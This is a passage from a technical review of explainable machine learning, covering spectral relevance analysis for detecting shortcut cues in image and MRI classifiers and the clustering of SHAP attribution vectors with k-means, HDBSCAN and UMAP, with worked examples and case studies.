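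They then repeated the test on about 4,700 photographs without airplanes. Plain bands of a suitable color raised the "aeroplane" output compared with most other fillings, and the effect was larger for bands above and below than for bands at the sides. The flaw was limited, since most of the network's relevance for airplanes was still on the airplanes themselves. The borders supported its predictions but usually didn't decide them.

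The Fisher vector model also used a plain background in the upper part of the image as a shortcut for recognizing airplanes. This shortcut was visible in the t-SNE plot but much less clear in the eigenvalues.

### Searching a thousand classes

Reading eigenvalues by eye is practical for 20 classes but not for ImageNet, which has 1,000. In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) automate this step. For each class, they cluster the rows of the eigenvector table in several ways and measure how far apart the clusters are relative to their spread. They average these measurements into a separability score, and the analyst starts with the classes that score highest.

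They tested the score on handwritten digits, with one data set for each digit from 0 to 9. In each data set, they colored 20% of the images of that digit, left everything else white, and trained a separate model. To check whether a model had learned the color as a shortcut, they colored every image in a validation set and measured the model's accuracy. On ordinary images, the models were right 98 to 99% of the time.

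For digits 0, 3, 6, 7 and 9, accuracy on the colored images fell below 30% and the separability score was high, so SpRAy correctly flagged the shortcut. The models for 2 and 4 had barely learned the shortcut, and their scores were low. But the model for 8 often mistook colored digits for an 8 even though its score was close to 0, and the model for 1 had a high score even though the color caused comparatively few errors. The score can therefore miss a shortcut, and it can be high even when the shortcut changes comparatively few predictions.

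On ImageNet, Anders and colleagues ranked the classes by score for the neural network VGG16. "Laptop" stood out because of a large cluster of almost identical pictures. Other clusters contained a watermark on garbage trucks, two watermarks on cartons, and mannequins' heads in pictures of stoles. The researchers then checked by hand for suspicious cues in the 20 highest-scoring classes, the 20 lowest-scoring ones and 63 random ones. Among the top 20, classes with higher scores were more likely to contain such cues. In the other two sets, the ranking was close to random.

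The people who developed the score also made these judgments, which depend on what a class is supposed to look like. The judgments would be hard to automate, as the "swimming trunks" class shows. Its two most separate clusters contained valid pictures of swimming trunks, and only the third, which showed bare male torsos, suggested a shortcut. A cluster may be distinct just because its pictures are similar, so someone still has to decide whether the evidence they share is legitimate.

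### Brain scans

In *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) applied LRP and spectral clustering to neural networks that classify brain scans. They trained the networks on 990 scans from 159 people with Alzheimer's disease and 990 from 201 people with normal cognition, matched by age and sex. They kept all of a person's scans in the same part of the data so that the networks couldn't succeed by recognizing individuals.

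They were interested in skull-stripping, a routine step in which software removes everything outside the brain from the scan. This creates a sharp edge around the brain that the original scan doesn't have. They trained on scans with and without this step, and also on versions in which every point was either black or white, which removes the texture of the tissue and keeps its shape. They made the black-and-white versions at three brightness thresholds:

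| Version | Accuracy, whole head | Accuracy, skull-stripped |
|---|---|---|
| Original gray levels | 71.1% | 81.6% |
| Black and white, middle threshold | 72.7% | 79.6% |
| Black and white, highest threshold | 78.0% | 81.6% |

Skull-stripping raised accuracy by about 10 points on the original scans, and removing the texture afterwards made little difference. The heatmaps of the skull-stripped models concentrated on the outline of the brain. Tinauer and colleagues conclude that the networks relied on contours that skull-stripping introduced rather than on the contrast between gray and white matter.

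The evidence for this argument comes mostly from the accuracies and the average heatmaps, with some support from spectral clustering. The outline is also less clearly an accidental cue than the source tag. Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, so the brain's outline contains real information about the illness. A network could be using that information, flaws in how the software draws the edge, or both. Comparing scans of the same people stripped by different programs would help separate these explanations.

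### The reproducibility study

Delzer and Bender provide the most demanding test of SpRAy so far. Their main subject is how to repair models that show Clever Hans behavior, and they compare five methods:

- Deep Feature Reweighting retrains the network's last layer on a small set of images in which the cue no longer predicts the class.
- Group DRO retrains the whole network and gives extra weight to the groups of images on which it does worst.
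- P-ClArC finds the direction that represents the cue inside the network and removes it.
- RR-ClArC finds the same direction and retrains the network with a penalty for responding to it.
- Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation alters images until the model changes its answer. When a teacher says that the true class has stayed the same, it adds the altered image to the training data with the original label.

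All except the last need to know which images contain the cue. In practice nobody has such labels, so Delzer and Bender used SpRAy to produce them. They tried it on five collections of images:

| Data set | What the model should recognize | Accidental cue | Usable labels from SpRAy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | Brightness of a small square | Brightness of the background | Both versions |
| CelebA Smiling | Smiling faces | Opacity of a watermark | One of two versions |
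| CelebA Blond | Blond hair | Gender | Neither version |
| Camelyon17 | Cancer in tissue samples | Color cast from the hospital's equipment | One of two versions |
| Follicles | Maturity of ovarian follicles | Size of the follicle | Yes (one version) |

Each collection except Follicles had two versions, with 1,000 images for training and validation. In one version, the cue matched the class in 98% of the images of both classes. In the other, the imbalance affected only one class. In both versions, the rarest combinations of class and cue had 10 images each.

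SpRAy gave usable labels for five of the nine data sets, but the labels were consistently accurate only for the artificial squares. In the version of the smiling-faces data set with usable labels, SpRAy labeled 30 non-smiling images as having the rare, bolder watermark, and only 20% of those labels were correct.

Even this result depended on human help. Delzer and Bender tried k-means, agglomerative clustering, DBSCAN and HDBSCAN on the eigenvectors, but these almost never produced usable labels, so they plotted the points in two dimensions and outlined the groups by hand. They also knew which cue they were looking for, and they doubt that someone without this knowledge would have found the same groups.

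The choice of network layer for the relevance scores mattered most. For the squares, a middle layer separated light and dark backgrounds better than a layer near the output. For the other usable data sets, layers near the output usually worked best. The number of eigenvectors mattered too, and heatmaps that looked clear to a person didn't reliably give better clusters. A user who doesn't know the cue has no obvious way to choose among these settings.

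Differences between the two tasks may explain why this result is unlike the success on horses, even though a watermark was a cue in both. The horse tag was either present or absent and appeared in about a fifth of the horse pictures. Delzer and Bender's watermark appeared in every picture with varying opacity, and the rare combinations made up only 2% of a class. A group this small can also stop being separate in the graph if the number of neighbors is too high. The group had 10 images, so with 10 or more neighbors per image, each one must link to at least one image outside the group.

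In some of the failures, SpRAy may have found other cues. In the pictures of blond and non-blond people, it grouped images by background color instead of gender. In one version of the tissue samples, it picked out images with a black bar, which by chance appeared only in the healthy class. Delzer and Bender needed groups based on the cue they had chosen, so these clusters were useless to them. Someone auditing the model would want to know about both cues, and could test whether they affect its predictions by changing the background or removing the bar.

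Errors in the labels sometimes made the repairs worse. Delzer and Bender measured average group accuracy, the mean of a model's accuracies on the four combinations of class and cue. On the follicles, RR-ClArC raised it from 72.5% to 79.8% with the true labels, but with SpRAy's labels it fell to 68.8%, which is worse than no repair. On one version of the squares, RR-ClArC reached 86.8% with SpRAy's labels but only 79.6% with the true ones. SpRAy's labels there were almost perfect, so the difference probably comes from choosing settings on a validation set with only two images in each rare group. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, which doesn't need SpRAy, had the highest average group accuracy on six of the nine data sets, even when the other methods had the true labels.

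## Centre-based and density-based clustering, with and without UMAP

In several of the graph-based studies, researchers looked at a two-dimensional plot of the cases to find or check their groups. Many applied studies of SHAP values go further and run the clustering algorithm on the plot's coordinates. Lin and Fukuyama divide the procedure into five steps, which in practice often look like this:

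1. Train a predictive model, usually a tree ensemble such as XGBoost.
2. Compute the SHAP values of every case.
3. Reduce the attribution vectors to two or three coordinates with UMAP.
4. Cluster the cases with HDBSCAN.
5. Describe each cluster, for example by its average SHAP values or by short rules about the original features.

Lin and Fukuyama call the third step visualization and note that analysts can use other methods at some steps. UMAP can't affect the clusters if it is used only to draw a plot, but if step 4 uses its coordinates, any distortion in them carries over to the clusters.

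### K-means and k-medoids

The simplest option for step 4 is k-means, which needs the number of groups, $k$, in advance. It starts from $k$ centers, often randomly chosen cases, and assigns every case to the nearest one. Then it moves each center to the average of its group and repeats both steps until nothing changes. The aim is to minimize the sum of squared distances from the cases to their centers:

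$$\sum_{g=1}^{k} \sum_{x \in g} \lVert \phi(x) - c_g \rVert^2$$

For the four credit applicants and two groups, the smallest possible sum is 2.67, for {A, B, C} and {D}. K-means doesn't always find this division. If it starts with centers at A and C, D joins C because it is 3 away from C and 3.61 away from A. The centers then move to (1, −1.5) and (−1, 0). Every applicant is already in the group with the nearest center, so the algorithm stops at {A, B} and {C, D}, with a sum of 4.5. Analysts therefore run k-means from many starting points and keep the result with the smallest sum.

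Minimizing the sum isn't enough to choose $k$, because adding centers never increases the smallest possible sum. For the applicants, it is 10.75 with one group, 2.67 with two and 0 with three. A common rule, the elbow method, picks the number of groups after which the sum falls more slowly, which here is two. The silhouette score is higher for three groups (0.50) than for two (0.44). Some software sets a default number of groups, which is no more objective. R Documentation's *SHAPclust* describes a function that runs k-means on SHAP values and makes four groups unless the user specifies another number.

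K-means works best when the groups are round and similar in size. It places the boundary between two groups halfway between their centres, even if the gap in the data is elsewhere, which is why it cut both of the parallel lines in the earlier example in half. It can also miss rare decision types. Suppose 1,000 applicants differ only in the SHAP value of their debts, which is spread evenly from −3 to 3, and all have a SHAP value of 0 for a fraud warning. Another 20 have 0 for debts but 5 for the fraud warning. With two centres, separating the 20 gives a sum of squared distances to the centres of about 3,000. Cutting the 1,000 in half and adding the 20 to one of the halves gives about 1,270, so this second division is better by the k-means criterion.

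K-medoids, which Ibrahim and colleagues used with rank distances, requires each center to be a real case and adds up distances instead of squared distances. It works with any distance measure and gives less weight to outliers. The medoid is also easier to interpret than an average. In the group {A, B, C}, the average SHAP value for the debt ratio is 0.33, which no applicant has, while the medoid is A or B. K-medoids still needs $k$ in advance and assigns every case to a group, including cases that resemble no others.

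### HDBSCAN, step by step

HDBSCAN groups cases in crowded regions and leaves the cases between those regions unclustered. Suppose seven applicants differ only in the SHAP value of one feature, and the values are 0, 0.5, 1, 5, 5.5, 6 and 14. The analyst sets a minimum cluster size of 3 and measures crowding by the distance from each applicant to the second-nearest neighbor.

1. **Core distance.** For each case, HDBSCAN finds the distance to its $m$-th nearest neighbor, here with $m = 2$. The applicants at 0.5 and 5.5 have a core distance of 0.5, the ones at 0, 1, 5 and 6 have a core distance of 1, and the one at 14 has a core distance of 8.5.
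2. **Adjusted distance.** It replaces the distance between two cases by the largest of three numbers: that distance and the two core distances. This moves isolated cases further away. The applicants at 6 and 14 are 8 apart, but their adjusted distance is 8.5.
3. **Density tree.** It builds a single-linkage tree from the adjusted distances. The three lowest applicants merge at height 1, and so do the next three. These two groups merge at 4, and the last applicant joins at 8.5.
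4. **Simplification.** It goes down the tree from the top. When a split separates fewer cases than the minimum cluster size, those cases drop out and the rest continue as the same group. The applicant at 14 drops out in this way. At height 4, the other six divide into two new groups, since each has three members.
5. **Selection.** It measures how long each group persists as the height falls, and keeps the non-overlapping groups with the highest total persistence.

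For the last step, HDBSCAN converts a height $h$ to a density $\lambda = 1/h$. The persistence, or stability, of a group $C$ is

$$S(C) = \sum_{x \in C} (\lambda_x - \lambda_C)$$

where $\lambda_C$ is the density at which the group appears and $\lambda_x$ is the density at which case $x$ leaves it. Each group of three appears at a density of 1/4 and dissolves at 1, so its stability is 3 × 0.75 = 2.25. The group at the top of the tree has a stability of only 1.62. HDBSCAN therefore keeps the two smaller groups, and labels the applicant at 14 as noise.

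If the second group of three moves closer, to 2.25, 2.75 and 3.25, the two groups merge at a distance of 1.25. Their combined stability is 1.2, compared with 4.9 for the top group, so by this measure there is one group. But the widely used Python library for HDBSCAN excludes the top group by default, so it still reports two clusters. An analyst who wants to know whether the cases form separate groups has to change this setting.

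HDBSCAN doesn't need $k$, but its minimum cluster size also affects the number of groups. With a minimum of 4, neither group of three would qualify, and the library would by default label all seven applicants as noise. Because HDBSCAN builds on single linkage, a chain of small steps can again connect two very different cases.

The noise label can be useful for finding unusual cases. If only one applicant was refused because of a fraud warning, k-means would group that applicant with others, while HDBSCAN would probably label the case as noise, and someone could then examine it.

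### What UMAP does to the vectors

UMAP starts from a nearest-neighbor graph, like the methods in the previous section, but gives every case its own scale. The weight of the link from case $i$ to its neighbor $j$ is

$$w_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\max(0,\; d_{ij} - \rho_i)}{\sigma_i}\right)$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the distance between cases $i$ and $j$, and $\rho_i$ is the distance from $i$ to its nearest neighbor, whose link always gets a weight of 1. UMAP chooses $\sigma_i$ separately for each case so that the weights add up to a fixed total. It then combines the two directions of each link, places the cases on a map, and pulls linked cases together and pushes unlinked ones apart.

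The user chooses the number of neighbors, the number of coordinates and the minimum distance, which controls how tightly UMAP can pack cases on the map. More neighbors make the map reflect broader patterns, and a minimum distance of 0 produces the dense clumps that suit HDBSCAN.

The separate scales hide how spread out a group of cases is. Multiplying all the distances within a group by ten also multiplies $\rho_i$ and $\sigma_i$ by ten, so every weight stays the same. UMAP therefore draws a group whose SHAP values differ by hundredths of a point much like one whose values differ by tenths. Cohen, Huan and Ni warn in *Shapley-based Explainable AI for Clustering Applications in Fault Diagnosis and Prognosis* that UMAP doesn't preserve densities, and that distances between clusters on the map may therefore mean little. This is a problem for HDBSCAN, which uses those densities and distances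 to choose its clusters.

A small distance between two applicants in the attribution space limits how much their scores can differ, but a small distance on the UMAP map doesn't, because UMAP coordinates have no unit.

### The COVID-19 symptom study

Much of the later medical work follows the approach that Cooper, Doyle and Bourke used in *Supervised Clustering for Subgroup Discovery* (2021). They analyzed symptoms reported by 2,479 people who had tested positive for COVID-19 and found 16 distinct symptom presentations, which simple decision rules could separate. *Clustering of disease trajectories with explainable machine learning* (Zheng, Allam and colleagues, 2026) reports that the procedure combined XGBoost, SHAP, UMAP and HDBSCAN, and gave better separated and more interpretable groups than clustering the raw features.

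The meaning of such groups depends on what the model predicts. Ortom's *Making useful clusters using SHAP values* (2022) describes a later article by Cooper in which the model predicts COVID-19 infection from a person's symptoms. A symptom matters for these clusters only if it helps the model recognize COVID-19. A model that predicts hospital admission could group the same patients differently. Cooper and colleagues left the link between their 16 clusters and patients' outcomes to future work, so the clusters have not yet been shown to be forms of the disease with different prognoses.

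The better separation is also hard to interpret, because UMAP pushes unlinked cases apart and so tends to make clusters look well separated. The decision rules are stronger evidence because they refer to symptoms, which anyone can check without the map. But short rules can also describe pieces of a continuous range. For example, "age under 40" and "age 40 or over" perfectly distinguish two groups that have no gap between them.

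Oropeza-Valdez, Padron-Manrique and colleagues (2024) later used the same combination on blood samples in *Exploring metabolic anomalies in COVID-19 and post-COVID-19*. They studied 111 metabolites (small molecules that the body makes or uses) in 142 samples from COVID-19 patients, 48 from people after the infection and 38 from controls. When they clustered the raw values hierarchically, glucose and lactic acid dominated the result because their values were so large. SHAP values from XGBoost avoid this problem.

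To describe the clusters, Oropeza-Valdez and colleagues trained a second XGBoost model to predict each sample's cluster and computed SHAP values for that model. These values explain what distinguishes the clusters, but not necessarily why the first model classified a sample as COVID-19.

### Engine failures and faulty chips

Cohen and colleagues tested the procedure on simulated jet engine flights from a NASA data set. They summarized each of 18 measurements, such as fan speed and altitude, with seven statistics. Adding the number of flights the engine had made, the type of flight and its duration gave 129 features. A small neural network predicted whether the engine was currently healthy, which of five components would eventually fail, and how many flights remained before failure. For each of 1,365 test flights, they used sampling to estimate Shapley values separately for each of the network's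 seven outputs.

Healthy and unhealthy engines were mixed together on a UMAP map of the raw features but separated almost perfectly on a map of the Shapley values for the health prediction. However, the network predicted health correctly about 98% of the time, so sorting the flights by predicted health alone would have separated the engines just as well.

The clusters of predicted component failures are more informative. For each component, Cohen and colleagues clustered only the flights for which the network predicted its failure, so a split between healthy and failing engines can't explain the groups. They applied UMAP and HDBSCAN to the ten highest-ranked features, and searched for rules with at most two conditions. Some of the rules for all seven outputs are:

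| Prediction | Rule for one cluster | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current health | At most 16 flights so far | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Current health | More than 32 flights so far | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Fan failure | Low average and upper-quartile fan speed | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Fan failure | At most 59 flights so far and high average pressure at the low-pressure turbine's outlet | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Low-pressure turbine failure | High average pressure at the turbine's outlet and low average temperature at the low-pressure compressor's outlet | 0.53 | 0.86 |
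| Flights remaining | Low average and upper-quartile altitude | 1.00 | 0.99 |

A rule's precision is the share of flights matching it that belong to the cluster, and its recall is the share of the cluster's flights that match it. The seven outputs had 16 clusters in total, and 12 of their rules had a precision above 0.85. The weakest rule, for turbine failure, had a precision of only about 0.5.

Altitude separated the clusters for the number of remaining flights almost perfectly, but it describes how the engine was flown, not how worn it is. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a model adjusted for operating conditions might show the wear more clearly. So even a very precise rule can describe a group that is of little use to a mechanic, though the model's developers can learn from it what to fix.

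Their other data set had 59,077 images from chip manufacturing. Experts had labeled about 1,000 of them as having one of two kinds of fault, and Cohen and colleagues treated the rest as normal. UMAP and HDBSCAN did not separate the faults when applied to 20 features extracted from the images. When applied to SHAP values from a neural network trained with the labels, they put most of the second kind of fault in one cluster and most of the first kind in two others.

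The share of images that HDBSCAN left out as noise fell from at least 2% to about 0.1%. This share is not very informative on its own, because the analyst can change it through HDBSCAN's settings. Tidy clusters also don't show that the underlying model is accurate. A second, weaker network produced tidy clusters with 0.5% noise, but it missed 27% of the labeled faults of the first kind, compared with 7% for the better network.

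### Liver-transplant candidates

In *Explainable Mortality Prediction for Liver Transplant Candidates with Hepatocellular Carcinoma*, Halimi, Houmani and colleagues (2026) kept UMAP but replaced HDBSCAN with k-medoids. Of their 11,647 patients with liver cancer who were waiting for a transplant, 448 died or became too sick for surgery within three months. A tree ensemble with eight variables predicted this outcome with an AUC of 0.835, compared with 0.782 for the best existing score.

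Halimi and colleagues reduced the SHAP vectors to three UMAP coordinates and clustered hospital visits with k-medoids. The silhouette score and a similar index were both best with seven clusters. K-medoids assigned every visit to a cluster, which suits a tool meant to assess every patient, and each medoid is a real visit that a doctor can look up.

The predicted risks of the seven medoids were 0.03, 0.29, 0.36, 0.42, 0.57, 0.72 and 0.98. Halimi and colleagues see this steady increase as support for the clustering, but dividing the patients into seven bands by predicted risk alone would also have produced an increase. The probabilities are also too high for the real waiting list, because the researchers trained the model on balanced samples in which half the patients came from the small group that died or became too sick.

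The differences in reasons are more convincing. The highest-risk cluster had signs of severe liver failure, such as high bilirubin and creatinine. The next had the highest levels of alpha-fetoprotein, a substance that some liver tumors release, which suggests that the tumor was the main danger. A doctor might treat these two groups differently.

It's less clear why this study needed UMAP to find them. The SHAP vectors had only eight entries each, so k-medoids could have clustered them directly. Distances between the full vectors would have kept the unit of the SHAP values, and each medoid would have been the most central visit of its cluster in the attribution space rather than on the UMAP map.

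### Can UMAP create groups that aren't there?

The main objection to clustering UMAP coordinates is that UMAP can split a continuous range of cases into separate pieces. Suppose twelve applicants differ in only one SHAP value. Six have values from 0 to 0.5 in steps of 0.1, and six have values from 0.9 to 1.4 in the same steps. The gap of 0.4 points between the two groups could easily be due to chance in who applied.

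If UMAP links each applicant to the three nearest others, it links the applicant at 0.5 to those at 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, and no link crosses the gap. Nothing then pulls the two halves together, so the distance between them on the map has no fixed relation to the original 0.4 points, and HDBSCAN may report two clusters. With five neighbors, UMAP also links the applicant at 0.5 to the one at 0.9, which connects the two halves.

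Some gaps in the map are real. The output of a tree ensemble changes in steps, so its SHAP values often have gaps, such as the one between −1 and 1 for the debt ratio in the credit model. Identifying the real gaps requires the table of SHAP values, because the map alone doesn't distinguish them from artefacts.

Cases that form a continuum can still yield neat clusters. *Multi-method phenotyping of Long COVID patients using high-dimensional symptom data* compared several clustering methods on 162 reported symptoms, which varied smoothly from patient to patient. Each method produced internally consistent groups, but other methods did not reproduce them. The comparison doesn't isolate UMAP's contribution, though, and SHAP values may have clearer groups than raw symptoms do.

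Cohen and colleagues measured a narrower effect, the randomness in UMAP's layout. They repeated UMAP and HDBSCAN on the raw chip features and compared the groupings by normalized mutual information, which is 1 when two groupings match and 0 when they are independent. The score stayed above 0.90, although the share of points labelled as noise varied between 2% and 7%, so the randomness had little effect on the main groups. But runs with the same settings can split a continuous range in the same place every time, so this agreement doesn't rule out artefacts.

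### The case for using UMAP anyway

One argument for UMAP is that density is hard to measure in many dimensions. If the $p$ columns are independent, normally distributed noise with equal variance, the squared distances between cases have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/p}$ times their average. This is 100% of the average with 2 columns and 12% with 129, where almost all cases are about equally far apart. HDBSCAN then has trouble telling dense regions from sparse ones. UMAP can make groups easier to find because it concentrates on near neighbors.

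*Machine learning of COVID-19 clinical data identifies population structures with therapeutic potential* used UMAP to reduce 28 clinical variables for 6,099 hospital patients, then found 29 clusters with a Gaussian mixture model, which treats each cluster as a bell-shaped cloud. Death rates differed markedly between clusters, and the differences helped to predict deaths in two later groups of 996 and 1,011 patients. This is good evidence that the UMAP coordinates preserved information about risk, but much weaker evidence that there are 29 kinds of patient, because cutting a smooth range of risk into 29 pieces would also give pieces with different death rates.

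High dimensionality is also less of a concern for SHAP values than for raw data. Unimportant features have small SHAP values, so 129 columns may behave like ten or fewer, though noise from sampling can bring the problem back.

### Clustering the full vectors

Zheng and colleagues show that clustering can work without UMAP. They simulated 3,000 patients with 30 independent features and four types of patient, one healthy and three ill. Each type of illness depended on two features of its own and one that all three shared. They trained a classifier only to distinguish ill from healthy, then clustered the SHAP vectors hierarchically. Each cluster contained only or almost only one type of patient, whereas clustering the raw features failed to separate the types.

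The raw features were designed to contain no clusters, as in Lin and Fukuyama's simulation, so the comparison favored SHAP values. The measure of success doesn't penalize splitting one type of illness into several clusters. But the clusters still matched the three types, even though the classifier was never given them.

Zheng and colleagues then used the same method to look for types of delirium after surgery, with data on 3,118 older intensive-care patients and 587 features. Even with this many features, they did not have to cluster the coordinates of a map, and they used t-SNE only to display the four clusters.

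*Prediction of cognitive performance by demographics, sleep, and brain morphometry* also clusters the full SHAP vectors, comparing k-means, spectral clustering and Gaussian mixtures, and uses UMAP for a two-dimensional picture. The researchers chose the final result partly by visual inspection, preferring clearly separated groups. If an analyst judges separation on a UMAP picture, the map's distortions can still influence the choice.

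An analyst who clusters UMAP coordinates can check the result in three ways. The analyst can also cluster the full SHAP vectors and see which groups appear both times, or change the number of neighbors, the minimum distance and the random seed, and distrust any group that depends on one setting. The most direct check is to measure the gap between two clusters in the original SHAP values. If the distance from a case in one cluster to the nearest case in the other is about the usual distance between neighbors, the map has probably split a continuous range.

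Principal component analysis is a safer way to reduce the number of dimensions. It projects the vectors onto the few directions in which they vary most. This can bring two cases closer together but never move them further apart, so a gap on the resulting map is at least as wide in the full vectors. The projection can hide groups, but unlike UMAP it can't widen a gap of 0.4 points into what looks like a clear boundary between groups.

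## Whether a SHAP vector states the model's reasons

K-means, HDBSCAN and the other clustering methods all take the attribution vectors as given. An analyst who finds a tight cluster and concludes that the model decides its members in the same way relies on three premises:

1. The SHAP vector of a case reflects how the model produced its output for that case.
2. When two cases have nearby vectors, the model treats them similarly.
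3. The clustering algorithm finds groups that really exist in the vectors.

The first two premises concern SHAP values, and the third concerns the clustering algorithm and the sample of cases. If either of the first two is false, even a perfect clustering algorithm can produce misleading groups.

*Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) points out that SHAP values depend only on the model's outputs when some of its inputs are masked. A decision tree and a formula that compute the same function therefore get the same SHAP values. (Path-dependent TreeSHAP is an exception because it uses the tree's own splits.) At best, a SHAP vector reflects how the output depends on the features, so the first premise can't be about the model's internal steps.

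A SHAP vector contains more information about a model than its predictions alone. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) argues that a logistic regression and an XGBoost model can make identical predictions on held-out cases and still have different SHAP values. The logistic regression can't represent an interaction between two features, so its SHAP values spread the credit over other, correlated features.

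### Exclusive-or

Exclusive-or outputs 1 if exactly one of two binary features is 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the features are independent and each is 1 half the time, so the baseline, which is the average output, is 0.5. For the input (1, 0), learning one feature leaves the average at 0.5, because the other feature is equally likely to match or differ. Learning the second feature raises the average to 1. Whichever feature comes second is credited with 0.5, so each feature's SHAP value, averaged over the two orders, is 0.25.

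| Input | Output | SHAP vector |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | (0.25, 0.25) |
| (0, 1) | 1 | (0.25, 0.25) |
| (0, 0) | 0 | (−0.25, −0.25) |
| (1, 1) | 0 | (−0.25, −0.25) |

Clustering these vectors puts (1, 0) and (0, 1) in one group, although they differ in every feature.

This grouping is defensible. In both cases the output is 1 because the features differ, and changing either feature makes it 0. The two cases also meet the definition of a decision type because the same features make the same contributions. *Explaining the data or explaining a model?* (2020) counts the equal credit as a strength of SHAP. XGBoost's built-in importance measure, by contrast, gave all the weight to one of the two features, which is misleading because neither feature is useful without the other.

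But the members of the group would need different advice on how to change their output, because the first feature has to go down for (1, 0) and up for (0, 1). The SHAP values are correct here, but equal contributions don't imply that the members have similar feature values or that the same change would help them all.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) proves a more general result. If a model multiplies $d$ independent features that each average 0, every feature gets the same SHAP value, $f(x)/d$, so clustering the model's SHAP vectors is the same as clustering its predictions. With two features, the inputs (1, 6), (2, 3) and (−2, −3) all have a product of 6 and a SHAP vector of (3, 3), but raising the first feature by 1 changes the output by 6, 3 and −3 respectively. Nearly identical columns in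 a SHAP table are a warning sign of this problem.

Lin and Fukuyama's simulation also had opposite input patterns with the same prediction, yet SHAP values separated them. The reason is that their scores contain main effects, which are the parts of a feature's effect that don't depend on other features. The first score contains $4x_1$ and $4x_2$ as well as $4x_1x_2$. Both features average 0, so the SHAP value of $x_1$ for this score is $4x_1 + 2x_1x_2$. Without the main effects, the two routes would have had identical vectors:

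| Score | Vector at (3, −3) | Vector at (−3, 3) | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4(x_1x_2 + x_1 + x_2)$ | (−6, −30) | (−30, −6) | 33.9 |
| $4x_1x_2$ | (−18, −18) | (−18, −18) | 0 |

The simulation therefore shows that SHAP values can separate two routes to the same output, but not that they always do.

### SHAP interaction values

A SHAP value combines a feature's main effect with its share of any interactions. In their 2018 paper, Lundberg and colleagues also introduced SHAP interaction values, which separate the two. For features $i$ and $j$, the interaction value is

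$$\Phi_{ij} = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-2)!}{2\,(p-1)!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracket measures how much more the two features contribute together than separately. Each feature gets half of the pair's total. A feature's main effect is its SHAP value minus all its interaction values.

Interaction values don't separate the two exclusive-or cases. For both, the bracketed term is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.5, so the interaction value is 0.25 and both main effects are 0. The analyst can still see from these values that all the credit comes from an interaction, which is a reason not to give the group shared advice about one feature.

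SHAP interaction values can separate other cases that plain SHAP values merge. Take the score $x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2$, with independent features that average 0. The inputs (1, 1) and (−3, −3) both have a score of 3 and a SHAP vector of (1.5, 1.5). But the main effect of each feature is 1 in the first case and −3 in the second, and the interaction values are 0.5 and 4.5. Separating these cases is useful because raising $x_1$ by 1 increases the first score by 2 and lowers the second by 2.

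With 333 features, interaction values give each case more than 55,000 distinct table entries instead of 333. Lundberg and colleagues estimated in 2019 that computing interaction values for their kidney data by sampling would take over three years of processor time, compared with almost two days for plain SHAP values. TreeSHAP is much faster, but computing interaction values still multiplies its running time by a factor of $p$.

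Interaction values can also mislead when three or more features interact. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) studies a three-way exclusive-or, where knowing any two features does not help predict the output. The index behind SHAP interaction values still gives each pair a score of ¼ or −¼, while some other indices give each pair 0 and so miss the interaction. The paper's alternative gives each feature separate scores for unique, redundant and joint information. In this example the scores are the same for all eight inputs, so they describe the mechanism but would not help cluster the cases.

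*High Dimensional Model Explanations* (2020) gives an example of the opposite error, a majority vote in which every pair of features has an interaction value of 0 even though the features interact. Consider a model that reacts when at least two of three warnings are present. Any two warnings add more together than they do separately if the third is absent, and less if it is present, so the two effects cancel.

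Another option is to credit interacting features as a unit. *Shapley Sets* (2023) considers the function $x_1 + 2x_2x_3$ at (1, 1, 1). All three SHAP values are 1, although setting $x_2$ to 0 would lower the output twice as much as setting $x_1$ to 0. The paper's method would give $x_2$ and $x_3$ a single joint credit. This makes the vectors easier to interpret, but the two exclusive-or cases would still get the same joint credit.

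### A copied feature

A different problem arises when features are correlated. Suppose a model reads only $x_1$, while $x_2$ is an exact copy of $x_1$ in all the data. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use this example to compare two definitions of what it means for a feature to be unknown:

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = E\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr] \qquad\qquad v_{\text{int}}(S) = E\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

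Here $X$ is a random case from the reference data, $x_S$ contains the explained case's values for the features in $S$, and $\bar S$ is the set of remaining features. Conditional SHAP fills in the unknown features by averaging over matching cases, and interventional SHAP draws their values from the whole reference set. These two methods gave different vectors in the overdraft example.

Suppose $x_1$ is 1 half the time, so the baseline is 0.5. As with the overdraft question, conditional SHAP splits the credit between the feature and its copy, while interventional SHAP gives it all to the feature that the model reads. The vectors for the case (1, 1) under this model and two others are:

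| Model | Conditional SHAP | Interventional SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Reads only $x_1$ | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.5, 0) |
| Reads only $x_2$ | (0.25, 0.25) | (0, 0.5) |
| Outputs 1 only if both are 1 | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.25) |

All three models give the same output for every real case, and conditional SHAP gives them the same vectors. Clustering can still separate the cases with $x_1 = 1$ from those with $x_1 = 0$, so the groups may be right, but the description of the groups is less reliable. If $x_2$ were a protected attribute such as gender, an auditor couldn't tell from the conditional vectors whether the lender's model used it or only a proxy for it.

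Janzing and colleagues argue that the interventional definition is correct. An algorithm's inputs cause its output, so to find the effect of one input you have to set that input and leave the others as they were. They stress that this concerns only the numbers fed into the algorithm, not causes in the outside world. They consider the conditional definition in Lundberg and Lee's original theory a mistake, which Kernel SHAP avoided in practice by using the interventional version as an approximation.

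Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between interventional and conditional SHAP depends on the question being asked. Interventional SHAP shows which inputs a particular model uses, and conditional SHAP shows which features carry information about its output.

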